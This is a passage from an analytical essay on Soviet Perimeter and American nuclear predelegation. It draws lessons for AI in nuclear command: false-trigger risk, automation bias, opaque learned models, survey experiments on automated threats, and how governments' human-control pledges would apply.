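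The logic is sound, but it is less clear how much pressure to fire early there was to remove. Podvig argues that Soviet planners had already rejected launch on warning as their main option and that their forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". If so, Perimeter supported an existing policy of waiting. Korobushin, however, told Hines and colleagues that his main objective had been to make launch possible as soon as the enemy's missiles were detected. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and he thought the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire in time. Surikov described preemption as the basic Soviet position, because knowledgeable officials did not trust the command system or the missiles to survive an attack. If Korobushin and Surikov were right, leaders were strongly tempted to fire early, and a system they trusted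 to outlive them could have eased that temptation, though the designers' intentions don't show that it did.

Secrecy was also a problem, because an American planner who had never heard of Perimeter could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't announce it in time to deter anyone. The real Soviet government never tried to explain its safeguards against decapitation to the United States. When Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

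This is a good objection to Perimeter as a deterrent, but it does not weaken the argument about restraint, which required only that Soviet leaders know about the system. Some Soviet officials evidently saw the problem, since the automatic mode that Podvig found in the documents would have included notifying the adversary that it was on.

### A false trigger in invented numbers

If the leaders wait, some of the risk of a mistaken launch moves from them to the bunker. A RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main pathways. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin said that it was not on and would be activated only during a crisis. That is a substantial protection, but a crisis can last a long time. Kataev said in the same conversation that his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime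 period".

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the safeguards combine. Suppose that in one crisis, with Perimeter switched on, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion and a 1 in 100 chance that the bunker loses its links to the leadership. Suppose also that a crew facing both conditions fires half the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2, or 5 in a million.

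But one event could cause both failures. A large conventional strike near a command post might shake the seismic sensors, raise the air pressure and cut the cables. If half of false reports coincide with lost links, the chance becomes 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000, which is 50 times higher than before. Without the crew, it would be 1 in 2,000.

The crew therefore halves the risk, but the assumption about shared causes changes it far more. Even halving may overstate the crew's effect. A crew that found the readings convincing and fired nine times out of ten would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 2,200. And if the officers also refused half the time after a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost much of the guarantee they built the system to provide.

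According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This goal would not have covered the case above, in which the leaders had given permission, the conditions appeared to be met and everyone followed the rules.

### Perimeter today

Russia kept the system after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending lavishly on modernization, and Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that Perimeter remained in place at a lower level of alert. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

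In September 2026, the Danish outlet Danwatch, the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published new evidence about a command facility inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, reports that procurement records showed large deliveries of building materials to the site, called Object 1335, between 2018 and 2024. Yesina quotes the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities.

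Many news organizations presented this as the return of Dead Hand. Podvig (2026) replied in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that Russia had never deactivated it. He accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade of the facility but sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed. He considers a survivable command system a normal part of running a nuclear force.

Russia no longer treats the system's existence as a secret. On state television's news site, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodarenok said that Perimeter would prevent an enemy from escaping retaliation by paralysing the leadership (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*). This publicity gives Perimeter some of the deterrent value it lacked in the 1980s, whatever its actual condition.

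Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports a more serious claim by one of Perimeter's developers, who says modernization has made it possible to proceed without the crew making the final human decision once leaders have activated the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is a prominent opponent of the Kremlin, though that does not make the developer wrong. The claim is about what the equipment can do, and Russia could have installed such a mode without intending to use it, much as Soviet officials once considered one but did not pursue it. So far the claim rests on one developer's word, while Podvig reads the wider evidence as showing that Russia still runs the system on Soviet principles.

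## What the two cases imply for AI in nuclear command

American predelegation and Perimeter both allowed nuclear retaliation to go ahead without the national leader. The argument that they are a warning about AI has four steps:

1. Fear of decapitation has twice led a nuclear state to loosen central control of its weapons.
2. Faster missiles and military AI are reviving that fear.
3. Letting AI judge whether an attack has occurred would add new dangers to the old ones.
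4. States should therefore rule out that step now, before a crisis makes it tempting.

Both cases support the claim that fear leads governments to loosen control over nuclear weapons, but as far as the evidence shows, neither government let a machine make the final decision. The United States gave generals authority to use the weapons and probably withdrew it later. Soviet designers reportedly proposed an automatic trigger, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it and Perimeter kept its human crew. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) treat automated launch as a serious danger but think most leaders are unlikely to choose it, partly because they dislike giving up personal control.

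This is only partly reassuring. The Soviets reportedly abandoned automatic systems partly because they were unreliable, and a government with that objection might accept a more reliable machine. Leaders who dislike giving up control could also favour automation, because predelegation gives power to a general who might misuse it or refuse to fire, while a machine is supposed to apply the rules the leader approved. A dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable from such a regime.

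### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that the United States might need an AI system that could order nuclear retaliation, because a president could run out of time to decide and send an order. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, but missiles cut that to half an hour or less. The paper quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection for most of their flight.

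"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" considers three alternatives to an AI system. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many deaths and redesign a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, which the article calls antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals' borders, so that they would have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Under the AI proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks, and the AI would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct it.

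Despite its title, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is closer to automated launch on warning than to a dead hand. They said their system would do more than Perimeter because it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and silence from the leadership. Their system could fire on warning, while the president was still alive and in contact, so an error in the warning sensors alone might start a war.

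They were more cautious than the title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They added that their main concern was that the United States deal with the loss of decision time, whether or not it built such a system.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons changed much less than claimed. The Avangard hypersonic glider is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where they could survive to retaliate.

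Instead of the machine, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and mid-air refuelling for the president's next plane. He also suggested giving submarines a "Letter of Last Resort", which could itself be a form of predelegation, like Eisenhower's.

His argument about submarines is persuasive, but it depends on their staying hidden. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that AI might help an enemy find them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) writes that if AI could reliably locate submerged submarines and mobile launchers, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and have more reason to strike first. AI could then revive the fear of a first strike even if missiles flew no faster.

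### Petrov's doubt and automation bias

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. That is possible, but if Podvig is right that the General Staff would have waited for explosions on Soviet territory, Petrov was one safeguard among several.

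Petrov doubted the warning system itself. If the readings are false, a program can apply its criteria perfectly and still report an attack, but a person can decide that the whole picture makes no sense, even when every indicator shows an attack.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can remove this benefit even when a person remains in place. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might simply believe the computer. Shanahan expects the bias to be worse in a crisis, when people are under extreme stress, with little time and ambiguous information.

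The Soviet Union also had a problem that year with VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing suspicions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, who cite a US intelligence review, the resulting bias contributed to a scare during the NATO exercise Able Archer, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Officials could mistake the program's output for independent evidence, although much of it reflected their own suspicions.

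AI might also make warning more accurate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. O'Brien, who opposes automated launch, gives an example from 1962, when American intelligence had photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. By then, American leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing what the photographs implied. A program that had connected them in time could have made the crisis much safer.

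More accurate warning reduces the danger only if people don't become too trusting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers believe one of them. A new system produces only two, but because it is nearly always right, officers believe eight out of ten of its alarms, and so accept an average of 1.6 false ones per decade. The system produces one-fifth as many false alarms, but officers believe 60 percent more of them than before, 1.6 instead of one. The new system is safer only if officers believe fewer than half of its false alarms.

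### Fixed rules and learned models

Perimeter's trigger followed fixed rules, so its engineers could list the conditions and a critic could work out which accidents might meet them. A model trained on examples derives its own criteria, and its designers may be unable to state them. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this opacity would make automated launch riskier than it was with a rules-based system like Perimeter.

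A learned model could also do the task better, because it could weigh far more evidence than a system that checks a few thresholds. It might distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear explosion more reliably, for example. AI has improved a lot since 2019, which weakens O'Brien's general doubts about whether computers can handle ambiguous data. But there is still almost no real data on nuclear war, so designers would have to train the model largely on simulations. It would learn what the people who wrote the simulations thought an attack would look like, and a real one might look different.

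An enemy would also try to deceive the model. O'Brien expects rivals to flood sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and a conventional war could then destroy the satellites and communications on which the model relied. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien points out that a Go player can always see where the stones are. A model trained to ignore missing data might miss a real attack, while one trained to treat missing data as suspicious might mistake a conventional strike on satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

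### Would an automated threat work?

A government might also automate its launch decisions to win a confrontation. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that the threat would be more believable if a machine would carry it out regardless of the consequences, and they tested this idea on British respondents.

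In a September 2023 experiment, 800 adults read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a second version, in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such strikes. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Automation raised the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also raised the share of people strongly opposed to the strikes from 10.9 to 20 percent.

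Participants in that version read a sentence saying that "a computer—rather than Putin" would have the final say. The second experiment, on about 1,060 adults in February 2024, left out that sentence and the matching one about Putin. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to cross the line.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent if Putin decided and 39.1 percent if the computer did, not a significant difference. Yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or may have thought backing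 down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Real governments would lack this advantage. A state could hardly prove its system was on by sharing the code, and it would have a reason to bluff.

The scenario was about coercion, whereas Perimeter was meant for retaliation after a decapitation strike. In the scenario, Putin was alive, the trigger was a conventional military response, and the purpose was to protect a conquest. The results therefore don't show whether an automated system would deter a nuclear first strike, but they do suggest that a state might build one to make its coercive threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the best protection against automated threats. Such forces would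 also reduce a state's defensive reasons to automate, but they would not stop an aggressor from automating for coercion.

### What the pledges would allow

Governments have promised to keep humans in control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Section 1638 of the US defence law for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association quotes the reports that governments prepared for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In its report, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Russia says that human judgment plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest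 military and political leaders. France refers to a promise it made with the United States and Britain in 2022.

Neither Cold War arrangement would clearly break most of these promises. The table applies the promises' wording to an American general with predelegated authority, the Perimeter crew, and a system that launches automatically once leaders have switched it on.

| Pledge | Allows the general? | Allows the crew? | Allows automatic launch? |
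|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| US law, fiscal 2025 | Probably | Probably | No, if it uses AI |
| US report, 2026 | Probably | Probably | No |
| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The general and the crew are human, which is all that "human control" clearly requires. The American texts refer to decisions by the president, but a general acting alone under the Furtherance instructions could arguably satisfy them, because those instructions were a presidential decision made in advance. The British strategy is stricter because it promises "human political control" at all times, and a general is not a politician. Russia's promise of oversight by the top leadership is harder to interpret, since that oversight would end when the leaders died, unless switching on Perimeter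 beforehand counts as oversight.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal raises the same question. A government could argue that its leader exercised human control by approving the rules, even if a machine later chose the moment and the targets. The American wording is better because it requires a person to act when the decision is carried out, but a crew that turned its keys on a computer's order might satisfy it.

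Section 1638 also covers only AI. The automatic trigger that Akhromeev rejected would have used sensors and preset conditions, which few people would call AI, so a similar American system might fall outside the section. The section is also not written as a ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists its title as a "Sense of Congress" and describes it as setting policy. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, lists the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch among the subjects of a fiscal 2027 defence bill.

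In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear states to declare that systems using AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although seven have endorsed human control in their own statements, before the vote or since.

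Schwartz and Horowitz want a legally binding agreement against automated launch, with each member writing the ban into its own law. They concede that other states might find compliance impossible to verify, but they think a state would face worse consequences for a violation if it had committed publicly. The American precedent supports acting early. Predelegation began when the United States had almost no early warning, yet it continued long after warning improved, and officials did not remove the requirement for a full strike on both the Soviet Union and China until 1968.

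A ban on automated launch would not cover how militaries already use AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, helping to analyse large amounts of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is nevertheless giving nuclear uses lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Shanahan worries about these other uses because their output can reach nuclear decision-makers without anyone telling them that AI produced it. A president could personally order a launch, and so keep the promise of human control, after reading a mistaken assessment that a language model had helped to write. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments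 that support nuclear options.
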